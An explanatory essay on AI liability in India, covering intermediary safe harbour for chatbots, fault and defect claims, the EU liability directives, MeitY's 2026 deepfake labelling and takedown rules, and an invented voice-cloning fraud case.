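An American court would decide whether the copying was fair use by weighing its purpose, the nature of the articles, the amount taken and the effect on their market. The source of the copies could also matter. In *Bartz*, the judge accepted Anthropic's scanning of lawfully bought books but not its copies from pirate libraries. The letter-writing tool would have a fairly good defence, but the news digest could fail because of its effect on the market for the articles.

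## Liability for AI harms, deepfakes and platform safe harbour

Chandola has no known signed piece on liability for AI harms, deepfakes or safe harbour, so it is unclear whom he would hold responsible and on what standard. He comes closest to the subject on one page of the January 2025 governance chapter he wrote with Anulekha Nandi and Debajyoti Chakravarty. Nandi alone wrote the Observer Research Foundation's March 2024 article on AI personhood and liability. telecomlive's *Establishing predictable AI liability in India*, which proposes extending existing laws to AI and grading responsibility along the supply chain, has no byline.

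### The March 2024 advisory and the Digital India Act

Nandi, Chandola and Chakravarty summarise the advisory that MeitY issued and revised in March 2024. It told "AI intermediaries" to make sure nobody used their AI to break the Information Technology Act or its rules. They also had to prevent bias and discrimination, protect the electoral process, and warn users that AI can be unreliable.

The authors write that the advisory "mandates" all this, which overstates its force, because a ministry cannot create new legal duties by sending companies a letter. According to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026), MeitY may address this by issuing a rule that would require intermediaries to follow its advisories, clarifications and codes of practice or risk legal action.

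The three authors also note that the proposed Digital India Act addressed safe harbour for AI intermediaries, but they do not say whether AI companies should have it. MeitY had not settled that question either. When it presented the proposal in March 2023, the minister of state, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, asked whether platforms needed a safe harbour at all. The chapter recommends a regulator that would adjudicate, but proposes no standard of liability for it to apply.

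### Services that host and services that generate

Indian courts have yet to decide whether an AI company can be an intermediary, though the phrase "AI intermediary" assumes it can. If a user posts a defamatory paragraph on a social network, Section 79 of the Information Technology Act can protect the network because a third party wrote the words. But if a chatbot writes the same paragraph in reply to a question, the words come from the company's own system. The definition of an intermediary, which Rajkotwala and Ghopesh tie to existing records, is also a poor fit because the answer did not exist until the chatbot produced it.

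AI companies can counter that the user's prompt is itself an electronic record, and that the definition of an intermediary includes providing "any service with respect to that record". On this view, the answer is the user's creation and the chatbot is a tool. That is plausible for a program that reads a user's script aloud, but much less so for a model that writes four hundred words in response to a six-word prompt.

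A company can be an intermediary for some of the content on its platform but not for all of it. Mondaq distinguishes AI that a third party offers through a platform from AI that the platform has built into its own service, such as Grok on X. X is an intermediary for what its users write, but Grok's replies do not seem to be third-party information. In January 2026, MeitY ordered X to act after Grok produced sexualised images of women at users' request.

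The government told Parliament on 29 July that whether a chatbot is an intermediary depends on the nature of the service and the functions it performs, according to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026). That is probably the right reading of the Act, but it gives a company little idea of whether it is protected until a court rules on its product. Outlook Business reports that the government is also reviewing whether AI companies should have safe harbour at all.

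If an AI company lost the safe harbour under Section 79, a claimant would still have to prove that the company did something unlawful, so the company would not be liable for everything its model writes.

### Fault, defect and causation

That can be hard to prove. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas attributes the difficulty to the opacity of AI systems, their ability to keep learning, and the number of companies involved. For example, a pharmacy's chatbot might recommend a dangerous dose. If one company developed the model, another adapted it for pharmacies, the pharmacy put it on its website, and the customer forgot to mention a kidney condition, each could blame the others.

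To prove negligence, the customer must show what a careful company would have done differently, but there are few settled standards for testing a medical chatbot. The pharmacy may be the easiest party to hold liable, especially if it ignored the developer's warnings.

A claim based on a defect avoids the question of carelessness but raises the question of what kind of defect it is. Mehrotra and Sharma (2025), in *Addressing Product and Service Liability Concerns in Artificial Intelligence*, note that European and American law distinguish manufacturing defects from design flaws. A manufacturing defect is a fault in a particular item, such as one cracked brake disc in a batch of sound ones. Customers of a chatbot usually share the same model, so the claimant will normally have to challenge its design or its warnings. One wrong answer doesn't prove the design was bad, since even a good model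 makes mistakes.

Causation may also be hard to prove. The chatbot may give a safe answer when the customer's lawyer repeats the question, either because its answers vary or because the developer has updated it. The companies hold the logs that would show what happened. They may also argue that the customer would have taken the same dose anyway.

*AI and Consumer Rights in India*, a 2026 Indian Institute of Technology Madras paper by Balaraman Ravindran, Omir Kumar, Sriya Sridhar and Vibhav Mithal, reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It tests the government's position that existing statutes are enough to govern AI, and finds the Consumer Protection Act broadly adequate for consumer-facing AI.

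Under the Act, a customer who bought the medicine from the pharmacy could claim against it without first working out which of its suppliers made the mistake. But the Act's procedure for proving a defect suits physical goods. A consumer commission can seal a sample of cooking oil and send it to a laboratory to test for adulteration, but it can't do the same with a model that runs on the developer's servers.

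The government's 2025 Guidelines recommend grading accountability by each company's role, as Mondaq's *Marking the beginning* explains. For example, the developer might answer for poor testing and the pharmacy for ignoring a warning. This divides responsibility fairly once everyone knows the facts, but it doesn't help the customer obtain them.

### The EU's two liability directives

The European Commission tried to address the problem of evidence in its proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's output. Bar and Bench dates the proposal's withdrawal to February 2025, when the Commission announced that it saw no prospect of agreement.

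The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It defines software, including AI, as a product, whereas Indian law leaves the question open. The manufacturer of a defective product is liable without proof of fault. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also presume a defect or causation when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, provided the claimant shows that the defect or causal link is likely.

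The pharmacy's customer would be much better off under this directive than under Indian law. India could borrow the disclosure rule and the presumptions by amending the Consumer Protection Act, without waiting for a general AI law. The directive covers death, injury, property damage and loss of personal data, but not purely financial loss.

### The synthetic media rules

India has moved faster on regulating deepfakes than on compensation for AI harms. On 22 October 2025, MeitY published draft rules that would require platforms to label synthetic content and verify users' declarations about it, according to Storyboard18's *MeitY releases draft IT Rules; targets deepfakes, synthetic content* (2025). Labels on images and videos would have to fill at least 10% of the visible area.

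MeitY issued the final rules on 10 February 2026 and brought them into force on 20 February. Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* points out that platforms had only ten days to comply. The rules cover audio and visual material that looks or sounds real, and MeitY replaced the 10% requirement with a "prominent" label. Singh (2026), in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*, lists exemptions for routine good-faith editing, accessibility improvements and some educational uses. The main duties are these:

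- Intermediaries must remove unlawful content within three hours of a valid court or government order. The limit used to be 36 hours.
- They must deal with complaints about nudity or impersonation within two hours, down from 24.
- Those whose tools make synthetic media must use technical measures to block unlawful material. They must label the rest and, where feasible, embed permanent metadata that helps to trace it.
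- Large social media platforms must ask users whether a post is synthetic and take reasonable steps to check the answer.

An intermediary that breaks these rules can lose its safe harbour. The three-hour limit took effect in February, though Singh still described it as a proposal in August.

These duties also complicate the dispute over who is an intermediary. MeitY wrote some of them for intermediaries whose tools create content, so it must think at least some generative services are intermediaries. But a ministry's rules cannot widen a definition that Parliament enacted, so a company could argue in court that it is not an intermediary and the duties do not apply to it. If it won, it would escape the labelling rules but lose any claim to the safe harbour.

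In April 2026, MeitY proposed requiring a "continuous and clearly visible" label for the whole duration of a video. The February rules do not state how long a label must stay on screen, so a platform might show it for one second of a two-minute video. MeitY added the proposal to a wider package of amendments published on 30 March, and on 21 April it extended the deadline for comments to 7 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology extended consultation*.

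It is unclear whether MeitY has adopted the change. On 6 August, the junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, still described the duty to the lower house of Parliament simply as "clear labelling", according to Prokerala's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026). The rest of the package was probably still pending later that month, when Hindustan Times reported that MeitY might issue the rule on advisories separately.

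### Over-removal and provenance

Prasada defends the February rules by arguing that labels and metadata let people recognise synthetic material before it deceives them. Officials also told Singh's newspaper, The Pioneer, that 36 hours was too long once a post had gone viral. That is hard to dispute, since a fake intimate video may do most of its damage on the first day.

Critics mainly worry that platforms will remove lawful speech. A platform may lose its safe harbour if it leaves a deepfake up, but it loses very little if it deletes satire by mistake. Because platforms have three hours to act, Singh expects them to rely on automated systems that struggle to tell a deepfake from parody or political commentary. Amnesty International (2026) makes a similar objection to the wider package of amendments. It also objects that the executive would control content without a court's prior approval,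 and that weakening the safe harbour would in effect turn platforms into "enforcement arms of the state".

How serious this is depends on the content. Few people would defend leaving a fake nude image online while a platform decides whether to remove it. A clip that mocks a minister in the minister's own voice is different, because that kind of satire depends on impersonation and the government may be the one ordering its removal. Setting a short deadline for removing intimate images and requiring court approval before political material is removed would answer much of the objection.

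The provenance rules have a different weakness because they depend on cooperation. A commercial image generator can embed metadata, but someone running an open model at home can leave it out, and re-recording a clip usually removes it. If people come to expect labels on AI content, they may also be more likely to believe a fake without one.

Checking users' declarations is supposed to catch such fakes. Policy Circle's *Why AI deepfakes regulation in India will fall short* calls this duty vague and burdensome, because new generators keep evading detectors and nobody has defined "reasonable and proportionate" checks. Policy Circle expects big technology companies to cope better than Indian start-ups. That is likely, although the duty applies only to large platforms, so the smallest firms are exempt.

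In *Safe harbour under siege after AI content rules*, Chandy and Mahesshwari suggest moving liability from the platform to the user or creator who fails to declare synthetic content. This puts the blame on the person who deserves it most, but a victim can get compensation only if that person can be found.

### A cloned voice used for fraud

The following example is invented. Kavita, a retired bank manager in Nagpur, posts videos about saving for old age. A fraudster copies 30 seconds of her speech into a commercial voice-cloning tool and makes a clip in which she appears to recommend an investment scheme. He posts it on a large social media platform at 9:00. Suresh, one of her followers, sees it and sends 300,000 rupees at 9:40. Kavita complains to the platform at 11:00, and it removes the clip by 13:00.

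The claims against the user, here the fraudster, are the simplest. He has committed cheating and cheating by impersonation under general criminal law, and section 66D of the Information Technology Act separately punishes impersonation by computer. Suresh can also sue him for deceit. Kavita can argue that he took her voice without consent, although no Indian statute expressly creates "personality rights". SCC Online's *Deepfake regulation* explains that courts have derived control over one's name, image and voice from privacy and defamation law. These claims are of little use if he used a false name and has already emptied the bank account.

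Suresh would have trouble using the Consumer Protection Act against the tool's maker. He never bought the tool, and the Act's product-liability chapter excludes purely economic loss. The tool also worked as its maker intended, so he would have to argue that it was badly designed because it let people clone a voice without the speaker's consent.

Suresh could instead sue the maker of the voice-cloning tool for negligence. He would have to persuade a court that the maker owed a duty to strangers whom its customers might defraud, that a careful company would have checked for consent, and that a check would have stopped this fraud. The maker would reply that a criminal's deliberate act caused the loss. Suresh's best answer is that fraud is an obvious use of such a tool. If the maker is an intermediary, it also had to label the audio and try to block unlawful clones. If it broke those rules, it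 could lose the safe harbour, and the breach would be useful evidence of carelessness, but the rules do not themselves give Suresh a right to damages.

Kavita may have the better claim. In 2024 the Bombay High Court granted the singer Arijit Singh an interim order against several AI voice-cloning services. It took the view that offering a tool that converts any voice into a celebrity's without permission violates the celebrity's personality rights. A court would have to extend that reasoning to someone known only to a few thousand savers.

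The platform hosted another person's post, which is the situation Parliament designed section 79 for. It also met the two-hour deadline for impersonation complaints. If the fraudster declared the clip genuine and the platform's detector failed to flag it, the platform should keep its protection as long as its checks were reasonable. Even without that protection, Suresh would have to show that the platform was at fault at 9:40, when nobody had complained.

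His case would be stronger if the clip was a paid advertisement that the platform had targeted at people saving for retirement, because one test under section 79 is whether the intermediary selected the recipients. In a 2023 trade mark ruling on Google's keyword advertising, the Delhi High Court held that Google was an active participant and could not rely on the safe harbour if the advertisements infringed.

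The faster deadlines would protect followers who might have seen the clip that afternoon, but they would not have helped Suresh, who had paid 80 minutes before Kavita complained. Europe's revised Product Liability Directive would not help him either, because he lost only money. The abandoned AI Liability Directive might have helped, since it covered fault-based claims. But a voice-cloning tool would probably not have counted as high-risk, so he could not have used the directive's disclosure rule to get the maker's records.
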